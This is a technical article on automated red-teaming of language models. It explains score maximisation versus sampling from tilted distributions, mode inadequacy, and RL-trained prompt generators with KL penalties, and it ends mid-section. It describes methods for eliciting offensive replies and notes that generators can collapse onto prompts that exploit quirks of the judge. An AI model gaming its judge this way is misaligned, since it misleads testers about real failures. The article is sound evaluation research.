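# Optimising for a score versus sampling from a distribution when generating test prompts for language models

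## Test prompts, scores and probability distributions

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it. Developers and outside evaluators learn how a model behaves largely by writing prompts for it and checking the replies. Because people write slowly, testers increasingly use a second language model or a search program to write the prompts. Such a test involves two systems: the *prompt generator*, which writes the test prompts, and the *model under test*, whose behaviour is being evaluated.

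A tester can use a generator to search for the prompt that brings out some behaviour most strongly, or can draw many prompts at random, with a higher probability of drawing those that bring it out. The two methods produce different test sets because of how language models assign probability to text.

Invented citations make a harmless example. When users ask for references, language models sometimes reply with neatly formatted citations of papers that don't exist. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gave the same prompts to ten commercial models (older ones by now) and checked the citations against three scholarly databases. Depending on the model, between 11.4% and 56.8% were fabricated. Every model did worse when the prompt asked for "recent" work than when it asked for "seminal" work, and 3,030 replies to prompts that did not ask for references contained no citations.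 Because the behaviour depends so much on the prompt, testers need to find prompts that bring it out.

### How a language model assigns probability to a text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

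$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

The only practical way to write down a probability distribution over texts is one token at a time. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{470}$ possible texts of a hundred tokens. No computer could store a probability for each of them, but a model only has to produce 50,000 numbers at a time, one for each possible next token.

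Drawing a text at random is easy. The program picks a first token according to the model's probabilities, appends it, has the model recompute the probabilities, picks a second token, and so on. Although each step chooses only the next token, the chance of producing any given text is exactly its probability under the product formula.

Finding the most probable text is harder than sampling one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, but it can miss the most probable text. Suppose a question opens with "Which" (probability 0.6) or "Name" (0.4). The best continuation after "Which" has probability 0.3, while the best after "Name" has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses "Which" and produces a text with probability 0.18, although the best text starting with "Name" has probability 0.36. Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step to reduce such errors. Even a perfect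 search returns only one text, the *mode* of the distribution. Random samples mostly look rather different from the mode, and nearly all of them fall in what information theorists call the typical set.

Few systems sample directly from the model's distribution. Most use a setting called temperature, $T$, which raises each next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Values below 1 favour likely tokens, and values above 1 make the probabilities more even. Many systems also cut off the least likely tokens. Without a cutoff, if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token sample will almost certainly include one, and the text after it will build on the mistake. These settings change the distribution, so test questions generated at temperature 0.6 are not samples from the distribution the model learned.

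Multiplying many numbers below one gives tiny results, so researchers usually report *perplexity* instead:

$$\mathrm{PP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right),$$

where $T$ is now the number of tokens again. A question of 20 tokens with probability $10^{-20}$ has perplexity 10, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Fluent text scores low and gibberish scores high. That makes perplexity a rough check on whether a person might plausibly have typed a prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, give a further reason to care: a simple filter can catch prompts with high perplexity, so a developer can easily block them.

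### Scores and tilted distributions

Write $x$ for a prompt. The *behaviour score* $r(x)$ is a number that measures how strongly $x$ brings out the behaviour the tester is looking for. The cleanest choice is a probability:

$$r(x) = \Pr(\text{the reply to } x \text{ shows the behaviour}).$$

A model's reply to a prompt is a random draw, so a tester has to estimate the probability that the reply shows a given behaviour. If the model answers a question 20 times and invents a citation in 6 of the replies, the estimate is 0.3. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability being estimated the elicitation probability of a query.

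A person or program also has to judge each reply, and any mistakes the judge makes carry over into $r$. Naser used an automatic pipeline, then had a model with web search recheck 75 citations that the pipeline had classed as fabrications, and eight of them were real. A generator optimised for high scores will select questions that fool the judge as well as questions that fool the model.

The *base distribution* $p(x)$ is the probability that a language model assigns to each prompt before any score is taken into account. For the citation example, it might come from a model prompted to write questions a student might ask. Most of its questions would be fluent and ordinary, and most would get honest replies.

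Combining the two gives the *tilted distribution*:

$$t(x) = \frac{p(x)\, r(x)^{1/b}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\, r(x)^{1/b}.$$

The constant $b$ sets how much the score counts, and it acts on scores much as temperature acts on token probabilities. With a very large $b$ the scores hardly matter and $t$ is close to $p$. As $b$ shrinks towards zero, the probability gathers on the prompts with the highest score. $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Here is how this works out for a toy base distribution with only four questions (all the inputs are made up):

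| Question | $p(x)$ | $r(x)$ | $t(x)$, $b=1$ | $t(x)$, $b=0.25$ | $t(x)$, $b=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding papers of a large field | 60% | 0.10 | 28.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Recent papers in that field | 30% | 0.30 | 42.2% | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| Recent papers on a narrow subtopic | 9% | 0.60 | 25.3% | 52.3% | 8.3% |
| Contorted request for a paper that could hardly exist | 1% | 0.95 | 4.4% | 36.5% | 91.6% |

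The peak moves as $b$ falls, from the plain request for recent papers at $b=1$ to the narrow subtopic at $b=0.25$ and the contorted request at $b=0.1$. A tester who reports "the worst question" has therefore chosen a value of $b$, perhaps without noticing. Maximising $r$ alone amounts to setting $b$ to zero, where $p$ matters only for breaking ties.

One can either find the peak of the tilted distribution or draw samples from it. At $b=1$, the peak is one question, while a hundred draws would contain about 28 requests for founding papers, 42 for recent ones, 25 on the narrow subtopic and four of the contorted kind. The difference is far larger with a real base distribution, because there are astronomically many prompts and the peak has only a tiny share of the total probability.

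*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) treats a wide range of language-model tasks as sampling in proportion to a base model's probability multiplied by a score. It shows that when the score is a probability and $b=1$, $Z$ equals the overall probability of the behaviour. In the table, $Z$ is 0.2135, so a question drawn from $p$ leads to an invented citation about 21% of the time. At other values of $b$, $Z$ can't be interpreted as this probability.

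Computing $Z$ exactly is infeasible because it would mean summing over every possible prompt. A search for the most probable prompt doesn't need $Z$, because it cancels when two prompts are compared. Sampling is harder because a generator writes from left to right, but only complete prompts can be scored. Choosing even the first token with the right probability would therefore require the scores of all possible continuations.

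Lee and colleagues use nearly this form for test prompts, but add a second constant that sharpens or flattens the base probability. They found it difficult to balance the score against the base probability. Too much weight on the score tends to produce odd, high-perplexity prompts that exploit quirks of the judge, while too much on the base probability produces fluent prompts that don't elicit the behaviour being tested for.

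### Measuring how far a generator is from its target

Let $q(x)$ be the distribution of prompts that a generator actually writes. The usual measure of how far it lies from the target $t$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D(t\,\|\,q) = \sum_x t(x)\log\frac{t(x)}{q(x)}, \qquad D(q\,\|\,t) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{t(x)}.$$

Both are zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. They are different quantities because the first averages over prompts from the target and the second over prompts from the generator.

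The forward direction, $D(t\,\|\,q)$, is *mass-covering*. It grows without limit as $q$'s probability for any prompt that $t$ produces approaches zero, so the generator must cover everything $t$ produces to keep it small. The reverse direction, $D(q\,\|\,t)$, is *mode-seeking*. Prompts that the generator never writes add nothing to the sum, so the generator can concentrate on one peak of the target while the divergence stays modest. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) calls the two directions "inclusive" and "exclusive" respectively.

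Suppose the target splits evenly between requests for recent papers and requests on narrow subtopics, and the generator writes only the first kind. The forward divergence is infinite, while the reverse divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The missing half contributes zero to the reverse divergence, but the generator has doubled its probability on the other half, which contributes the $\log 2$. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, describes the reverse direction as allowing collapse to a single mode "without penalty", which is slightly too strong. The penalty is small and finite, which is enough to explain why the reverse divergence is called "mode-seeking".

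Estimating the reverse direction requires samples from the generator, which the tester can easily produce, whereas estimating the forward direction requires samples from the target, which the tester may not have.

KL divergence also explains where the tilted distribution comes from in practice. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, describe the common way to train a generator, which is to maximise the average reward minus a constant times $D(q\,\|\,p)$, so that the prompts stay close to natural language. Aboulalaâ gives the exact solution to this kind of problem, which is the base distribution multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\text{constant})$ and rescaled. With $\log r(x)$ as the reward and $b$ as the constant, the solution is $t(x)$. The labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" need some care here. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement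 Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that the reward, the base model and the size of the constant also shape the target, and a target with a single narrow peak will give narrow results in either direction of the KL divergence.

### Can it fail, in how many ways, and how often?

If a tester wants to know whether a model can invent a citation at all, one example is enough, however strange the question was and however the tester found it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe this use of adversarial testing (often called red teaming) as a kind of "existence proof". Searching for the highest score suits this purpose well. But a search that finds nothing may simply have been a poor search, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions against inferring low risk from such a result.

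Finding out how many different ways the model fails requires a set of prompts. A developer who fixes the model's handling of one contorted request has not fixed its trouble with narrow subtopics. Hong and colleagues describe the ideal as finding *all* the prompts that elicit unwanted replies. A set of a thousand successful prompts may still fall far short of that ideal if they are all rewordings of the same three.

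Estimating how often the model fails in use also requires a set of prompts, but variety is not enough. The prompts have to occur in the proportions in which users would send them, or the tester has to know how to correct for the difference. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists this among the minimum requirements for any inference from a test to deployment, and calculates how many prompts are needed. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, a tester needs 299 independent ones to push the chance of seeing no failure below 5%. If it fails on one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give the general rule that a failure of probability $\mu$ shows up about once in $1/\mu$ ordinary runs. They also note that finding an input that causes a failure does not establish how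 frequent the failure is.

People can easily mistake evidence that a model can fail for evidence of how often it fails. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison in which one method got 392 tries per request and the other got one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Both figures are correct success rates for that request, but only the 1% is the rate when somebody sends it once.

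The choice of prompts can change a measured rate just as much. *GhostCite* (2026), a second audit of invented citations, tested 13 models and found that 14.23% to 94.93% of citations were invalid, depending on the model. A DeepSeek model had the lowest rate, about half the 28.9% that Naser measured for DeepSeek-V3.1. The audits used different prompts and checks, and possibly different versions of the model, so the gap does not mean that either figure is wrong.

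A tester also cannot take the rate directly from a tilted test set. In the toy table, questions drawn from the tilted distribution at $b=1$ lead to an invented citation 35% of the time, against 21% for questions drawn from $p$. The tilted rate is higher because the tilt deliberately favours questions that elicit invented citations. The 21% is the rate for the generator's questions, and it applies to real users only to the extent that their questions resemble those drawn from $p$.

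## Why the most probable text is not a typical one

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. That sequence has probability $0.9^{100}$, so it turns up about once in 38,000 runs of 100 tosses. Nearly all the other runs have around 90 heads.

Any particular sequence with exactly 90 heads is much less probable than 100 heads:

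$$0.9^{90} \times 0.1^{10} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-15}.$$

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, an all-heads sequence of 100 tosses is about 3.5 billion times more probable than any particular sequence with ten tails. But there are about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ sequences with ten tails, and their combined probability is 13%. Sequences with 85 to 95 heads have a combined probability of 94%. A search for the most probable sequence compares individual sequences, so the number of similar ones doesn't affect the result.

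The *typical set* makes "somewhere around 90 heads" precise. Call $-\log P(x)$ the surprise of a sequence $x$. The average surprise over random samples is the entropy of the distribution, $H$. With natural logarithms, $H$ is 32.5 for 100 tosses of this coin. A sequence with 90 heads has a surprise of 32.5 too, while all heads has only 10.5. Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, a doctoral thesis on language models, defines the typical set as the sequences whose surprise is close to the entropy:

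$$\{x : |-\log P(x) - H| < \varepsilon\}.$$

Swapping one head for a tail adds $\log 9$, about 2.2, to the surprise. With $\varepsilon = 11$, the typical set is therefore exactly the sequences with 85 to 95 heads, which excludes the all-heads sequence because it is too probable. The set holds 94% of the probability but only about $3 \times 10^{17}$ of the $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ possible sequences.

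Longer sequences make the gap wider. In 1,000 tosses, more than 99.99% of runs have between 850 and 950 heads, and the probability of all heads is about $10^{-46}$.

A language model's text works in much the same way, except that each toss has tens of thousands of possible outcomes and their probabilities depend on the earlier tosses. The all-heads sequence has a perplexity of 1.11 per toss, compared with 1.38 for a sequence with 90 heads. An unusually low perplexity can therefore be a sign that a text is not a typical sample.

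A run of all heads is unrepresentative but otherwise fine. When researchers first looked at the most probable outputs of translation systems, they found bad translations.

### Translation systems and the empty string

A translation system is a language model that assigns probabilities to translations of a source sentence. Developers normally used beam search to look for the most probable translation, so a poor result might come from the search or from the model's probabilities.

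Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, separated search errors from model errors with a search that is certain to find the model's most probable translation. Each added token lowers a translation's probability, so once a partial translation is less probable than the best complete one so far, no continuation can overtake it, and the program can drop that branch. The search starts with beam search's answer as the best so far, so it can drop many branches early.

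In a test on 2,169 English news sentences translated into German, the most probable translation was the empty string for 51.8% of the sentences. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure out of 100 of overlap with a human translation. Beam search with ten partial translations scored 30.3, partly because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of sentences. Widening the beam to 100 found a few more of the most probable translations, but the output became too short and the score dropped.

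In three other systems, the most probable output was empty for 25.8% to 47.7% of sentences. This was most common for long sentences and happened for nearly all those above 40 tokens. Stahlberg and Byrne interpret this as a serious failure of the models, caused by a bias towards short outputs.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, thought that researchers were blaming the models for a problem with looking at the mode (searching for it is usually called "MAP decoding"). They trained six systems to translate German, Sinhala and Nepali to and from English. The German systems had 5.9 million sentence pairs of training data, while the other four had very little. The test inputs included sentences held back from the training data and sentences from separate test collections, which for Sinhala and Nepali differed a good deal from the training text.

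For each input, they drew 1,000 samples from the model's distribution, with no temperature setting or cutoff. They checked whether the samples included beam search's translation, and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations sampled. The ranges below are across language directions.

| | Held-back sentences | German test collection | Sinhala and Nepali test collections |
|---|---|---|---|
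| Inputs whose beam-search output appeared among the samples | 54.3–92.2% | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |
| Average probability covered by the samples | 16.4–57.8% | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Inputs for which all 1,000 samples differed | 3.3–37.0% | 41.5–46.7% | 52.1–87.3% |

A translation with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time, so for most of the Sinhala and Nepali test sentences, the translation that beam search returned was probably less likely than that. The second row shows that 1,000 samples covered less than 1% of the total probability, because the models spread it over so many translations.

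The empty string was also rare. It appeared at least once for 7.2% to 29.1% of the held-back inputs and 2.8% to 33.3% of the test inputs, depending on the language direction. For those inputs, it appeared an average of 1.2 times in 1,000 samples. Eikema and Aziz didn't run an exact search on their own systems, so they could only infer from the earlier study that the empty string was often the mode. The two results are compatible, because a string with a probability of one in a thousand can be the most probable one if every other string is less probable.

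The samples also resembled human translations in length and word statistics, while beam search's outputs were usually too short. This is decent evidence that the models had learned more than their most probable outputs suggested, but a random sample is not necessarily a good translation. On METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, single samples averaged 22.4 on the test collections, against 28.6 for beam search.

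The two authors suggested drawing 30 samples and keeping the one most similar, on average, to the rest. This scored 28.8 overall, beating beam search on Sinhala and Nepali (26.0 against 24.3) but losing on German (34.4 against 37.1). It seems a more sensible choice than the mode for anyone who needs a single text to represent a whole distribution, because it depends on where the samples cluster.

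### Loops and the likelihood trap

A translation has to match its source, which limits the acceptable outputs, whereas generating test prompts is more like open-ended writing, where many continuations are acceptable. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, studied open-ended writing with GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters. They gave it the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each method. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

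| Source of the text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced text that was far more probable than human writing, and much of it was repetitive. This is partly because each time a phrase repeats, the model assigns a higher probability to its repeating again. Very wide beams reduced the repetition, but mostly by producing shorter texts. In one example, the model stopped immediately with a beam width of 64 or more, so the output was again the empty string.

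Plain sampling produced text that was *less* probable than human text, and often incoherent, because the model gave too much total probability to unlikely tokens. Nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, here 95%. This brought the perplexity close to that of human text. So text that is typical of a model may not be typical of what people write, and a tester who samples prompts from a model inherits any errors in its distribution.

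In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations with very different probabilities on a five-point scale. The ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58, then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this the *likelihood trap*. Their samples were 30 tokens long, so the turning point corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. One continuation of a sports report, with a log-probability of −14, mostly copied the prompt, while a sensible one had a log-probability of −74.

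The samples were all the same length, so a bias towards short text can't explain the fall. The turning point is less certain, because it comes from 100 texts and one model, and raters in a related experiment agreed with each other only weakly. Zhang and colleagues report that texts above the turning point accounted for less than 0.5% of the probability, but they also found prompts for which nearly half the samples lay above it.

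They then tried to use the finding by discarding every text above the turning point and sampling the rest in proportion to the *whole text's* probability raised to a power. The ordinary temperature setting instead acts on one token at a time. Suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability. Two texts begin with A and have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and two begin with B and have probabilities of 0.25 each. Squaring the four probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives A a share of 57.6%. Squaring token by token leaves A at 50%, because the first token is chosen without regard to what follows.

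Raters liked the whole-text method less than any of the ordinary methods. Among equally probable texts, they preferred those sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to plain samples. A text's total probability is therefore an incomplete guide to its quality, even below the turning point.

### What makes the mode bad?

Researchers disagree about the cause. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) lists earlier authors who blamed an inherent bias towards short sentences, the models' architecture, or how developers trained them. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that the cause is a property of language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious and so keep departing from the most predictable next word. If so, we should not expect the most probable text under a model trained on human writing to sound natural.

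Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue instead that rare faults in the training data can make the most probable output a bad one, even if the model learns the data perfectly. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally likely good translations, and with probability $\epsilon$ one of ten equally likely bad outputs appears instead. Each good translation then has probability $(1-\epsilon)/20$ and each bad output has probability $\epsilon/10$. A bad output is more probable than a good one only if $\epsilon$ is above one third.

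Suppose the task is to write the abstract of a scientific paper, and there are $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts. Bad outputs become more probable than any single good abstract once the share of faulty training examples, $\epsilon$, passes about $8 \times 10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion is faulty, even a perfect model's most probable output is bad, though someone sampling from the model would almost never see the fault. This happens because the faults are all alike, while the probability of a good output is spread over many different texts.

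Real training data contain faults of this kind. Yoshida examined Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings widely used to train translation systems. In 0.39% of its 1.9 million German–English pairs, the German text has an empty English counterpart. If a model reproduces that rate for a sentence with more than about 256 equally good translations, the empty string is more probable than any of them.

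Yoshida and colleagues ran an exact search on a Chinese–English system and found that the mode was empty for 57.7% of sentences. As the source sentences got longer, the probability of an empty translation fell, yet the empty string was the mode more often. The same explanation fits this pattern, because longer sentences have more acceptable translations, so the probability of each one presumably fell faster than that of the empty string.

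If the faults are the problem, a search that excludes them should find good text. The same researchers therefore searched for the most probable translation of a given length, up to 12 tokens. When the length allowed a complete sentence, the results were nearly always fluent and relevant. For one news headline, the empty string had a probability of about one in 2,700, while the most probable 12-token translation, an accurate full sentence, had a probability of about one in 15,000.

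The length experiments in the 2019 study support the same conclusion, though less clearly. When Stahlberg and Byrne required only that a translation be at least a quarter as long as its source, many of the results were still too short. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9, slightly above beam search's 37.0 on the same sentences. They saw the short outputs as a sign of model bias. But Europarl also contains truncated translations, including a German sentence translated only as "And", and such errors would also make short fragments more probable.

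If developers remove empty examples before training, Yoshida accepts that a model which still gives the empty string some probability has made an error. He suggests that the error may be reasonable, since a model that has seen many texts end too early might well generalise to a text that ends at once. Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, makes generalisation the central explanation for poor modes. A model has to assign probabilities in contexts that never occurred in its training data, and this spreads probability over many outputs. On this view, good modes are possible but should not be expected. This is a position paper, and its hypothesis still needs to be tested experimentally.

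These explanations are largely compatible, and all depend on the probability being spread over many texts. The fixed-length results are good evidence that faults account for at least some of the bad modes, but they don't show that faults account for all of them, because exact search required too much computation beyond short outputs.

The mode can still be atypical once the faults are removed. Yoshida gives the example of a four-word sentence in which each slot has one common word with probability 10% and 90 rare words with probability 1% each. The most probable sentence uses the four common words and has a probability of one in 10,000, while about 66% of samples contain no common word. The mode is a good sentence, but test prompts like it would miss most of what the distribution produces.

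Sometimes a user wants an atypical text. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling mistake. As in the coin example, with correct words as heads, a typical story has about ten mistakes and the most probable one has none. (The paper gives the chance of a story without mistakes as $10^{-100}$, but that is the chance of getting every word wrong. The right figure is about 0.00003.) The story without mistakes is the better model for a translation or a factual answer, but a worse one for a test meant to reflect what users type, including their spelling mistakes.

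### Models tuned to follow instructions

Developers now tune language models to answer requests, which changes the distribution. Yoshida and colleagues measured the effect on LLaMA-7B and on Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it tuned to follow instructions. They searched for the exact mode of each model's reply to 1,000 prompts. The mode was an empty reply for 70.7% of prompts with the original model, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco.

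Tuning evidently removed many of the empty modes, probably because the tuning examples always contained full replies. But Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 prompts, and Guanaco's was often a fragment of the prompt. With both tuned models, the empty modes tended to come from open-ended requests, which have the most good replies.

Excluding faults is harder when they come in several kinds. For the original LLaMA-7B, the researchers trained a classifier to steer beam search away from bad replies. Human raters preferred the steered replies 55.0% of the time and the ordinary ones 30.5%. But the classifier learned from a model of human preferences, so it may have selected for general quality as well as screening out faults.

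These were small models even in 2023, and the researchers lacked the resources to search the largest public ones, so the percentages can't be applied to current systems. Yoshida sketches how the problem could persist in a large chatbot. If a request for a sonnet has $2^{100}$ equally good answers, a short refusal is the mode if its probability is above $2^{-100}$. But when Yoshida asked GPT-4 for a sonnet 20 times in July 2023, 18 of the replies opened with the same word. Tuning can reduce the variety of a model's samples, and when there are fewer likely answers, the mode may be a better answer.

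The typical set also has a consequence for models tuned towards a reward, and for the tilted distribution $t(x)$ of test prompts, which has the same form. Taking logarithms of its definition gives

$$\log t(x) = \log p(x) + \tfrac{1}{b}\log r(x) - \log Z.$$

Over a large set of samples from $t$, the average of $-\log t(x)$ is close to the entropy $H(t)$, which is a fixed number. Therefore

$$\text{average of } \log p(x) + \tfrac{1}{b}\,\text{average of } \log r(x) \;\approx\; \log Z - H(t).$$

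The right side doesn't depend on the particular sample, so a set of prompts that stays typical of $t$ can have a higher average base log-probability only if its average log-score is lower. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) derives a trade-off of this kind for tuned models and uses the sampling settings to control it. For instance, a higher temperature can give less probable text with a higher reward. The peak of $t$ is the prompt that maximises the total on the left, so this limit doesn't apply to it. A search for the peak moves further from the typical set each time it raises that total.

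## Test-writing models trained for reward, from 2022 to 2026

Plain sampling finds failures only as often as they occur under the base distribution. To find more, a tester can train the prompt generator with a reward for prompts that cause failures. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) compared this approach with three simpler ones in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They tested a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and also used Gopher to write the questions. They used a smaller classifier to detect offensive replies.

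In zero-shot sampling, the simplest method, the researchers gave Gopher the first line of a list of questions to ask someone and sampled half a million questions, of which 18,444 drew an offensive reply. For few-shot sampling, they put five of the half-million questions into the prompt as examples, drawing them at random but favouring those with high scores. They also used supervised learning to train the generator on the questions that had drawn offensive replies.

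The fourth method was reinforcement learning. The generator wrote questions, the classifier's score for each reply determined a reward, and training made well-rewarded questions more likely. To stop the generator from collapsing onto a single question, the researchers added a penalty for KL divergence from the supervised model that training started from. They tried making the penalty 40%, 35% and 30% of the training objective.

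| Method | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot sampling | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot sampling | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised training | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, 40% penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, 35% penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, 30% penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
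| Paid human testers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Self-BLEU uses BLEU, a measure from translation research, to calculate how much of each question's wording also appears in the others. A high value means the set is repetitive.

With the weakest penalty, the generator drew offensive replies 11 times as often as zero-shot sampling, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", typically asking what someone would do if they were invisible. Variety fell abruptly as the penalty weakened. With a 40% penalty, the questions were about as effective and varied as those of the human testers, but at 35% they were already highly repetitive.

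Few-shot sampling did surprisingly well in another test with a smaller, 7-billion-parameter generator. As the researchers favoured high-scoring examples more strongly, offensive replies rose from 5.4% to 13.4%, while Self-BLEU hardly changed (33.1 to 33.7). But the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 6.8% to 36.1%. Self-BLEU measures how varied the wording is, so it can't detect this change in the kind of question.

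### What the KL penalty changes

Without a penalty, a generator gets the highest average reward by always writing the best-scoring prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would be true even if training tried every possible text and the reward were exactly right, because any probability on a lower-scoring text would lower the average.

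With a KL penalty, the optimum is the tilted distribution, and the derivation is short. Let $R(x)$ be the reward for prompt $x$ and $b$ the weight of the penalty. Training maximises

$$J(q) = \sum_x q(x)R(x) - b\,D(q\,\|\,p).$$

Written for any reward, the tilted distribution is

$$t(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{R(x)/b}}{Z},$$

and $R(x) = \log r(x)$ gives the earlier formula. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

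$$R(x) = b\,[\log t(x) - \log p(x) + \log Z].$$

Substituting this into $J(q)$ makes the $\log p(x)$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$J(q) = b\log Z - b\,D(q\,\|\,t).$$

The first term is the same for every generator. The second is zero when $q = t$ and negative otherwise, so $t$ is the optimum. The penalty measures KL divergence from the base distribution, but optimising the whole objective minimises KL divergence from the target, in the mode-seeking direction.

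The four questions of the toy citation example show how much difference this makes. With $R(x) = \log r(x)$ and $b = 1$:

| Generator | Average reward | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only the contorted request | −0.051 | 4.605 | −4.656 |
| Writes only the request for recent papers | −1.204 | 1.204 | −2.408 |
| Samples from the base distribution | −1.789 | 0 | −1.789 |
| Samples from the tilted distribution | −1.286 | 0.258 | −1.544 |

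The contorted request has the highest score, so a generator that writes only this request would rank first without the penalty. With the penalty, it ranks last, below even the untrained base distribution.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that tuning a model involves two separate tasks, choosing a target distribution and getting the model to match it. The target may be narrow, or the trained generator may fail to match a varied one.

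### Why training still narrows the prompts

A weak penalty makes the target narrow, as the toy table showed for small $b$. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* stresses that a fixed difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. If two prompts are equally likely under the base distribution and have rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, the first is 2.7 times as likely under the target at $b = 0.1$. It is 22,000 times as likely at $b = 0.01$ and about $10^{43}$ times as likely at $b = 0.001$. A generator that perfectly matched the target at $b = 0.001$ would in practice never write the second prompt.

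This may also explain the abrupt change in the Gopher experiment. The reward there was $-\log(1-s)$, where $s$ is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. If we take the weights at face value, a 40% penalty corresponds to $b = 0.4/0.6$ and a 30% penalty to $b = 0.3/0.7$. Under the target with the 40% penalty, a question with $s = 0.99$ is about 350 times as likely as an equally natural one with $s = 0.5$. With the 30% penalty, it is about 9,200 times as likely. These figures are rough because the training also rescaled its rewards.

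*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal generator under a KL penalty gives some probability to everything the base model can produce, and infers that such a generator cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but the generator can still collapse in practice, because a prompt with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never turn up in a test.

If two prompts have equal rewards and the base model writes one 1,000 times as often as the other, that prompt is also 1,000 times as likely under the target distribution, whatever the value of $b$. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* treats this as a second cause of poor variety, and proposes raising the reward of good outputs that the base model rarely writes until all good outputs are equally likely. This helps a tester who wants to find every kind of failure, but it removes the information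 about which prompts are common, which a tester needs to estimate how often failures occur.

If every prompt either always succeeds or always fails, then as the penalty weight $b$ shrinks, the target approaches the base distribution restricted to successful prompts, which may be very varied. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why training can still narrow the generator's output. The generator may be unable to match that target, in which case the objective ranks imperfect generators. The weaker the penalty, the more a small advantage in success outweighs any other difference between them.

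Suppose one generator writes varied prompts, succeeds 95% of the time and has a KL divergence of 6 from the base distribution. Another succeeds 99% of the time by always writing the same 20-token question, which has a base probability of $10^{-20}$. Its KL divergence is $\log 10^{20}$, or about 46. If the penalty is $b$ times the KL divergence, the second generator gets 0.04 more reward and a penalty that is $40b$ larger, so its total score is higher whenever $b$ is below about 0.001.

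The direction of the divergence matters too. Suppose a target gives three kinds of prompt probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a generator can write only one kind but matches the target's proportions within that kind exactly. If that kind has probability $w$ under the target, the mode-seeking divergence is $\log(1/w)$.

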